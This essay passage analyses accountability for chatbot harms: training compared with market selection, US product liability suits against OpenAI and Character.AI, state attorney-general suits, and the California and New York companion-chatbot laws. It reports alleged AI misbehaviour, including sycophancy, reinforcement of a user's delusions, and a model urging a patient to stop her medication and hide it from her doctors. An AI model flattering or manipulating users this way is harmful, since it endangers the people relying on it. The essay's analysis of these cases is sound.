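The usual argument for treating a trained model as a seller is that training selects answers much as profit selects products. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian pointed out that markets can favour profitable firms even when their owners don't know why they are profitable, because unprofitable ones close. Training can likewise make approved answers more common without the model wanting approval, so the model counts as a seller if the term covers anything that comes to supply what customers reward.

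It is much less like a seller when something goes wrong:

| | Human adviser | AI company | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What approval brings | Fees and repeat work | Revenue and investment | Similar answers become more likely |
| What it can lose | Savings, a licence | Revenue, damages | Nothing, because it owns nothing |
| Reputation | Follows her from client to client | Attaches to the brand | The public may judge it, but it doesn't carry that judgement from one customer to the next |
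| Lawsuits | Clients can sue her | Users can sue it | Nobody can sue it |
| How a penalty changes later advice | She remembers it | Staff change their decisions | The company retrains, instructs or withdraws it |

An adviser who loses a client over bad advice has a reason to do better with the next one. When a user gives up on a chatbot, her departure affects the model only if the company records it and uses it in training. Any penalty then depends on how the company chooses rewards and weights, which can go wrong, as in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, where the model replaced one fault with another.

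Retraining has one advantage over disciplining a careless doctor, which is that it changes the model's answers to everyone rather than the behaviour of a single doctor. For accountability purposes, the company is still the seller, because it has customers and money to lose, and the model is more like its product.

### Lawsuits

Whether a chatbot is a product is also a legal question. In much of the United States, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes, even without being careless. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information.

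Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, had taken a different view in May 2025 in a lawsuit that a mother brought against a rival company, Character.AI, after her teenage son's suicide. Conway allowed claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case won't produce a binding precedent.

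The largest group of suits is in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California brought 12 of them together on 3 February and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, and that two of the dead were 16 and 17. The request alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, and lists stored memories, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy" among the defects. The allegations are unproven, and the order decides only where and how the cases will proceed.

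California courts have two main tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. Under the second test, if a company tested several versions of a model and released the most flattering because users preferred it, its internal records of the rejected versions might serve as evidence that a safer design existed. Users' approval would count as a benefit of the design but wouldn't settle the case.

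In the lawsuit brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI has argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This defence holds the user responsible, just as consumer sovereignty leaves the choice to the user. It is more convincing when a user ignores a clear warning than when the product has encouraged that use.

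A suit from October 2026 concerns medical advice, a credence good. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o designed a plan for her to stop taking her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firmer rule than its guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a strict limit and could have set one for medical advice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since retired the model, which it removed from the app a day after she died.

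The Wan case shows how published standards can make a developer more accountable, since plaintiffs can use them to argue that it chose the wrong priorities. That legal risk also gives a cautious company a reason to publish less. A court can't correct a model that is no longer in use, but it can award damages to the family and so give the company a reason to train its next model differently.

Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. One of the California suits comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the family's claim that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The victims' families in the Florida cases are also third parties. Liability can therefore protect people who can't rate the chatbot or cancel a subscription,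 provided the harm is serious and they can connect it to a particular conversation.

States can sue without waiting for an injured user. On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Nebraska, filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot's agreeable design leads it to reinforce delusions and encourage dangerous behaviour. They want penalties, damages and changes to how it works (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). Florida had filed the first such case in June. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*).

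The sums could become large enough to affect how companies train their models. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But lawsuits deter harm only to the extent that companies expect to pay for it. Suppose a flattering style does $5,000 of damage in one conversation out of 10,000, an average of 50 cents per conversation. If one injured person in a hundred discovers the cause, sues and wins the full amount, the company expects to pay half a cent per conversation. A company that considers only its legal bills would spend no more than that on prevention. Punitive damages and state penalties can make up some of the difference.

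### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators can also set rules before anyone is hurt. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet users' social needs and sustain relationships with them. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

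New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces it.

Both laws deal with the most dangerous conversations and with users mistaking a machine for a person. Neither limits how much weight developers may give users' approval in training or requires them to test for sycophancy before release. An AI companion that flatters an adult for hours can comply with both laws if it gives the required notices.

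### Harms that neither exit nor liability covers

Market pressure and lawsuits overlap on severe, visible harm and leave gaps elsewhere:

| Harm | Would users leave? | Could someone sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | Yes | Rarely worthwhile, but leaving is enough |
| A death or a serious injury | Often too late | Yes, if the conversation survives and a court accepts that it contributed |
| A misread lease that costs a tenant £300 | Not if she never finds out | Not if she never finds out |
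| Months of reassurance that delay a painful decision | Probably not, because each answer is pleasant | Hard, because no single answer is wrong |
| A quarrel that lasts longer because the chatbot took one side | No, the user is satisfied | The other person has little to claim and may not know about the chatbot |
| More extreme political opinions across millions of users | No, they think the chatbot is unbiased | No individual has a clear injury |

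Part of the problem with the misread lease is that the tenant may not notice the mistake. If an outside body tested chatbots on tenancy law and published the error rates, tenants could choose between them without catching each mistake themselves. Such tests would let buyers compare part of what is otherwise a credence good, as crash tests do for cars.

The quarrel is a harder case, because better information for the user wouldn't necessarily help her sister. If the user reads that a chatbot tends to take its customer's side, she may prefer it for that reason. A state could sue on behalf of people like the sister, but it would have to show that the company broke a law or created a public nuisance. The evidence would mostly be average differences between groups in experiments, such as how often people apologised. A court couldn't tell from those averages which sisters would otherwise have received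 an apology.
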